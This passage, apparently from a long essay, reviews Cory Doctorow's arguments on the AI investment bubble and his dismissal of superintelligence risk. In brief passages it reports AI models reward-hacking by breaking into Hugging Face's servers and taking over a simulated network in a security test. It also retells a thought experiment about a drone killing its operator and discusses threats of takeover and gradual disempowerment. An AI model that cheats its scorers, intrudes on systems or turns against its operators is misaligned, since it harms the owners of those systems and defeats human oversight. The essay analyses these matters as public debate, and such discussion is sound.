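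He also told François that inference isn't getting cheaper. He is wrong about this, at least for a fixed standard of work. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about four hundredths of a cent. The total bill can still rise, because customers want the newest model and give it longer tasks.

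The claim that AI companies lose money on every question is too strong, because they can charge businesses that pay per request more than each request costs. They do lose money on free questions with no advertising beside them, and may lose money on heavy users who pay a flat monthly fee.

Doctorow has a better argument, which doesn't depend on AI companies losing money on every question. Customers can change models easily. He told François that when Anthropic released a Claude that was better than ChatGPT, "everyone just switched". If rivals cut their prices as quickly as their costs fall, customers get most of the benefit and the companies still have to pay for the next model. In his 2023 Locus column, he compared AI's subsidies to Uber's. Uber eventually became profitable, partly by raising fares, but it had few competitors left by then. An AI company that raised its prices now would have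 several, including some that give their models away. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat for two months in the autumn of 2026, according to Fortune. Two months isn't long, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, but it spends two dollars for each dollar it earns, so it can't afford a long pause in growth.

### Worse than 2008?

Doctorow discussed the AI bubble with the financial analyst Demetri Kofinas in *The AI Enshittification Bubble*, an episode of Hidden Forces recorded in July 2026. According to the show's summary, he expected more damage than the 2008 financial crisis caused and a fall in share prices rivaling that of the 2020 pandemic. He and Kofinas also discussed why people who never chose to invest in AI would suffer. Many pensions hold index funds, which buy every company in an index in proportion to its size. When seven companies make up 35% of the market, about $35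 of every $100 in such a fund is invested in them.

By Doctorow's own numbers, the fund would lose roughly 25% if shares in all seven companies fell by 72%, as in his Amazon example, and nothing else changed. American shares fell by about 34% in early 2020 and by more than half between 2007 and 2009. The fund would lose that much only if the damage spread to other companies.

In 2008 the damage spread through debt, because banks had borrowed heavily against mortgages that failed together. Tom Worthington, replying to Doctorow's column on an Australian mailing list, expected something more like the dot-com crash, which hurt investors but not many other people. Neon Vagabond's *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow* agreed that AI was a bubble, and the largest yet, but argued that Doctorow was too pessimistic about the consequences, since most of the so-called AI companies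 have other businesses. Doctorow's column does contain an answer to them, because it describes data-centre companies that borrow against their chips, which lose value very quickly, and others whose debts will outlast their contracts with customers. The outcome depends on how much of this debt there is and who holds it, and he gives no total.

Some of the industry's leaders accept part of his forecast. GeekWire noted that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expect a setback followed by a recovery that brings huge benefits. Amazon is a precedent, since it lost money for years and survived the dot-com crash. Doctorow answers that Amazon and the early web had excellent unit economics and AI doesn't. This overstates the strength of dot-com businesses, since Pets.com sold pet supplies for less than it paid for them. Doctorow also told Democracy Now! that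 business magazines in 1999 ran articles on how bosses would cope with workers who demanded the web, while today's articles are about how bosses can make workers use AI.

### What a crash would leave behind

Doctorow judges bubbles partly by what they leave behind. WorldCom, a telecoms company, collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud, but its fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground, and Doctorow says his fast home internet runs over some of it. He expects the AI bubble to leave behind cheap chips, people skilled in applied statistics, and small open models that can run on a laptop or phone. Such models can already transcribe audio, describe images and summarise documents. He thinks that without the bubble, people would have been pleasantly surprised by them and called them "plugins". When someone in charge of AI strategy at Cornell asked for his advice, he told them to prepare for a time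 when chips cost ten cents on the dollar.

Zitron disagreed with Doctorow in October 2025, when they appeared together at the Seattle Public Library. "This is not useful infrastructure at all," Zitron said, according to GeekWire. Doctorow replied with examples of useful work, such as searching hours of podcast audio for a quotation or giving radiologists a second look at an X-ray.

These examples show that the software is useful, but not that the data centres will be. Fibre lasts for decades, while Doctorow says that data centres need new chips every two or three years. He appears to be mistaken, however, when he writes in his column that tens of thousands of chips normally burn out in a single 54-day training run, which would leave little to salvage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and chip faults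 caused only some of them. Used chips should therefore be worth something for a few years, if somebody can pay for the electricity.

Doctorow expects most of the large models to disappear. He told the Seattle audience that the number left after a crash "very likely could be zero", though he wouldn't say it must be. Bankruptcy might save some of them, as it saved the fibre. A buyer who picked up a model and its servers for very little would only have to cover the cost of running them, so the model's survival again depends on whether customers would pay more than it costs to answer their questions.

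Someone at the library asked when the bubble would burst. Zitron said, "No later than Q3 2026." Doctorow replied that "the market can remain irrational longer than you can remain solvent", and he didn't name a date in his 2026 interviews either. Zitron's deadline passed on 30 September 2026 without a crash. Because Doctorow set no deadline, a year without a crash can't count against him. A fairer test of his argument is whether OpenAI can pay its costs without new money from investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI fell $10.9 billion short.

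## What he tells interviewers about superintelligence and AI risk

Doctorow wants critics to burst the AI bubble, so he judges a criticism of AI by how much money it would cost the industry. Near the end of his Seattle lecture, he listed deepfake pornography, election disinformation and machine-made advertising. He called them terrible and harmful, but said eliminating them all would reduce AI companies' expected income by an amount that rounds to zero. He then said the same of "all that 'AI Safety' nonsense", meaning the people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at most tasks) and existential risk (the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control).

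Doctorow has told interviewers that adding more words and chips to a word-guessing program won't give it a mind, that people who say AI might end the world are helping to advertise it, and that a ban on ending the world wouldn't cost AI companies anything. These claims don't depend on each other, so someone could expect superintelligence within a few years and still agree that talking about it sells chatbots.

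### Horses and locomotives

Doctorow said that expecting a bigger language model to become sentient is like breeding faster and faster horses and expecting a mare to give birth to a locomotive. He thinks developers can improve language models without getting any closer to creating a mind.

He may well be right about minds, but the people he is answering mostly worry about what AI will be able to do, and an AI doesn't have to feel anything to do it. The paperclips in Doctorow's lecture come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else on Earth, including people. The machine doesn't hate anyone. Doctorow described the fear as one of an AI "attaining sentience and turning us all into paperclips", but the machine in Bostrom's story doesn't need to be sentient. The book's reviewer on the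 Effective Altruism Forum made a similar objection, pointing out that a virus isn't conscious either.

In October, David Moscrop of Jacobin asked Doctorow what AI is. He answered that people have applied the label to something different every five to ten years since the mid-1950s. In his account, they call a program AI when it does something they think requires a conscious mind, and move the label once they realise the task doesn't require one. This is a good account of the word, but it undermines the horse analogy. Chess seemed to require a mind until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. If people have repeatedly been wrong about which tasks require a mind, a machine's lack of one is a poor reason to expect it to fail at the next task.

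He also explained to Jacobin why developers keep adding data. Suppose an effect has two causes that occur together 99.9999% of the time. In a thousand examples, one will almost never appear without the other, so a program can't determine whether both matter. In a billion examples, one will appear without the other about a thousand times, which may be enough for the program to distinguish their effects. So a program can learn things from more data that it couldn't have learned from less. Developers also give models problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever worked.

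By the end of 2026, this had greatly improved the models. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859, so no model could have copied the answer from its training data.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in, whereas the organisers of a hacking contest usually leave a flaw for players to find. Both models did original security research, which is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's description of a hacking chatbot as a front end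 to a database of old contests. But the test favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

None of this shows that a language model has a mind. Quillette's reviewer of the book called the models astonishing and also said that they aren't "thinking" about anything, and both could be true. But a capable enough model could be dangerous whether or not it thinks, just as a horse that could pull a freight train at sixty miles an hour would be dangerous to stand in front of even though it isn't a locomotive.

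### "The problem is the nukes"

Salon's interviewer, Troy Farah, cited a report that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human input, and asked whether the technology might spiral out of control. Doctorow replied by bringing up *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war while playing what it treats as a game. He was terrified of nuclear war as a child, but his fear was that a warning system would mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles and set off an automatic launch, not that a computer would have a will of its own. "The problem is the nukes," he said, arguing that if AI weren't in charge of them, some other risky automation would be.

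Doctorow conceded to Salon that there is reason to worry about a system that makes unavoidable errors and kills faster than anyone can review its decisions. He therefore accepts that AI can be very dangerous without being sentient. When Farah raised the idea of a treaty or a moratorium, while fearing that it might backfire, Doctorow said he didn't think AI needed one. He wants countries to keep to the Geneva Conventions at the very least, and war crimes tribunals to try anyone who blows up a hospital, whether or not they were following an AI's instructions.

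Doctorow is right that the weapons are the main problem, but the danger also depends on who or what decides to launch them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Doctorow argues that hurried human checkers miss a machine's rare mistakes, so he has a particular reason to want someone like Petrov checking such warnings, with enough time to think.

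Michael Walker of Novara Media asked Doctorow in September whether today's AI threatens life on Earth or whether that's hype. According to Novara's summary, Doctorow thinks claims that AI might develop "an agency of its own" exaggerate what it can do and help executives sell overpriced shares. Walker also asked about the Hugging Face break-in, which Doctorow attributes to models reusing old human tricks.

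Even if he's right about that, the models still cheated by breaking into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, which is close to what some safety researchers fear. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and a model can sometimes get one by fooling whoever does the scoring. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This kind of cheating is behind the worry. Walker ended by asking whether AI is really intelligent or only a simulacrum of intelligence, and whether it matters, though the distinction made no difference to Hugging Face.

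### Does fear sell AI?

In Seattle, Doctorow said of AI safety people that "AI bosses love these weirdos," because an AI powerful enough to destroy the world could presumably make a lot of money. He had been developing this argument since at least June 2023, when he wrote in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Doctorow, 2023) about a US Air Force colonel's speech. The colonel had described a simulation in which a drone with orders to kill the enemy killed its own operator, who kept getting in the way. The colonel later admitted that the simulation was only a thought experiment. The story spread much further than the correction, and Doctorow explained the story's appeal by saying "it's got a business-model."

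He gave Salon a fuller version, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ask investors from a Gulf state for money. The investors could instead spend it on rebuilding a gas terminal that would keep their economy going. The pitch for AI is that its makers are about to create God, and that even their critics say so.

The colonel's story is a good reason to check a frightening anecdote before repeating it. But the Gulf investors are imaginary, and Doctorow doesn't name any real ones who invested because of a warning. Besides, a burglar-alarm company benefits when people talk about burglaries, but we learn how common burglaries are from crime figures, not from the company's motives.

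Many of the warnings also come from people with no AI company to promote. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* lists the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those calling for urgent action, though it adds that fear of AI could itself threaten our safety. Hinton could be wrong, but he isn't trying to sell Google's products, since he left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. According to Forbes Australia, he said in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

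The computer scientist Cal Newport argued on Ed Zitron's podcast that AI executives really are terrified of what they're building. In September, Doctorow (2026) accepted in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* that some of them are sincere. He thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics who spread the same story to raise share prices, and that each group believes it's using the other.

This is a believable picture of a large company, but it weakens the argument from motive. If believers and cynics give the same warning, the cynics' reasons for giving it don't show that the believers are mistaken. The warnings apparently stopped being good for business when people in the AI industry began to call for a moratorium. Doctorow says Nvidia, which sells them their chips, then faced the prospect of its best customers telling everyone to stop buying. By his account, its chief executive suddenly began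 saying that the chips were for ordinary cloud software and weren't being used to make God.

### What a ban would cost

In Seattle, Doctorow said that no AI company's revenue forecast has a line for "Income from turning the human race into paperclips," so banning companies from doing it wouldn't cost them any investment. That would be true of a law that banned only the extinction itself, but such a law couldn't be enforced afterwards, and campaigners instead want to stop companies from building the dangerous systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had already called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

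Two more recent attempts to restrict AI go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, as Reason (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal (2026) in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The companies may have to explain those warnings in court, even if the warnings are advertising.

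Either measure, if it succeeded, would cost AI companies a lot of money. Doctorow thinks the bubble lasts only as long as investors believe in growth, and few would keep believing if the companies weren't allowed to build their next models. Since he wants the bubble to burst quickly, his reason for resisting a moratorium may be tactical. He told Salon that AI's "extraordinariness is foundational to the investment bubble", and a law against superintelligence does treat AI as extraordinary. He would rather people thought of it as a plugin, like the new features he has been getting in his word processors since 1981. But even an investor who took the law as evidence of AI's power would have to ask what the company could sell.

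### Has he changed his mind?

Doctorow argued most directly with an opponent in April 2026, at the Bronfman Lecture in Montreal, where he appeared with Bengio and the writer Astra Taylor. Bengio told the audience that AI was about to become superhuman, and that even the possibility made it irresponsible not to take precautions. He runs LawZero, an initiative that wants an international consortium to build AI that is safe, open and available to everyone.

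In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow compared this to Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God: a believer gives up a few pleasures at worst and may gain eternal happiness. "How do you know when you've lost?" he asked. He said the industry had spent $1.4 trillion without finding God in the word-guessing program, and Altman says he needs another two or three trillion. He added that Elon Musk wants to take the planets apart and build a shell around the sun to collect its energy, and saw no reason why Musk would stop at one sun if it weren't enough.

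This is a good question for investors, but it doesn't answer Bengio. The trillions are the cost of building AI, and Bengio was asking for protection against it. Pascal's argument also relies on an infinite reward, which makes even a tiny chance worth betting on. Replying to this kind of comparison in *AI risk is not a Pascal's Wager*, Ozy Brennan doubts the higher estimates of the danger but argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify substantial precautions, since governments routinely plan for risks of that size. Doctorow could say the chance is far below 1%, but he hasn't offered a number.

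The rest of the column is friendlier. Doctorow recognised "kindred spirits" among the doomers, because he also fears artificial lifeforms that people created and no longer control, though the ones he fears are limited liability corporations. He pointed out that an order from Trump could shut Denmark out of the American software it depends on. He offered Bengio a deal in which they would first build free, open and auditable alternatives to American technology, and Doctorow would then help to fight the "evil god" if it still threatened. The comparison with corporations is hard to reconcile with his point about horses, because a corporation isn't sentient either.

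In *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, a July review of the book for Washington Monthly, Jain (2026) found Doctorow alert to the industry's circular financing but not "freaked out" about an existential threat. In Jain's reading, Doctorow expects AI to stay useful without causing mass unemployment, and doubts that AI agents will become as common as the hype suggests, partly because companies won't let outsiders index their prices. Doctorow had already praised AI in Seattle as a source of handy plugins, though the review's headline implies a change of heart. On the day the review came out, he told This Is Hell that arguments about a word-guessing program "waking up and becoming God" were absurd and a distraction from politics.

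His opinion of the technology barely changed between December 2025 and October 2026. He became more generous towards some of the people who fear it, calling them "weirdos" in December but describing them as potential allies by April. In September, he was still calling the believers among AI companies' management "Singularity-crazed maniacs".

### Reverse centaurs inside AI safety

The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer thinks Doctorow has more to offer the AI safety movement than he realises. Some safety researchers worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which institutions hand decisions to machines one by one, because each handover saves money, until people can no longer take them back. This could happen without any machine seizing power. Doctorow's radiologist, who approves scans too quickly to read them and slowly forgets how to read them, could be an early case. The reviewer wants the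 movement to treat reverse centaurs both as a harm in themselves and as a step towards losing control.

Both camps think that a handful of companies have too much control over AI, and both distrust assurances that a human will check what it does. An engineer who has to approve thousands of actions by an AI agent is in much the same position as the radiologist.

Doctorow's best reply is that present harms have identifiable beneficiaries and known remedies. If a hospital fires nine radiologists, its accounts show who kept the savings. A tribunal can try a commander for bombing a hospital, and drivers can form a union and bargain over the cameras in their vans. None of this requires settling what AI will be like in ten years. In his column on the Montreal debate, Doctorow said powerful corporations already use technology to spy on and impoverish workers, and don't need intelligent machines to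 do it.

That is a strong case for starting with present harms, and some of the remedies would also help against larger ones. A rule that gives human checkers enough time is useful whether the AI is reading X-rays or running a power grid. But the argument doesn't justify ignoring superintelligence, because the people trying to build it are just as easy to identify. The November lawsuit names five companies and relies on California's ordinary laws against unfair business practices.
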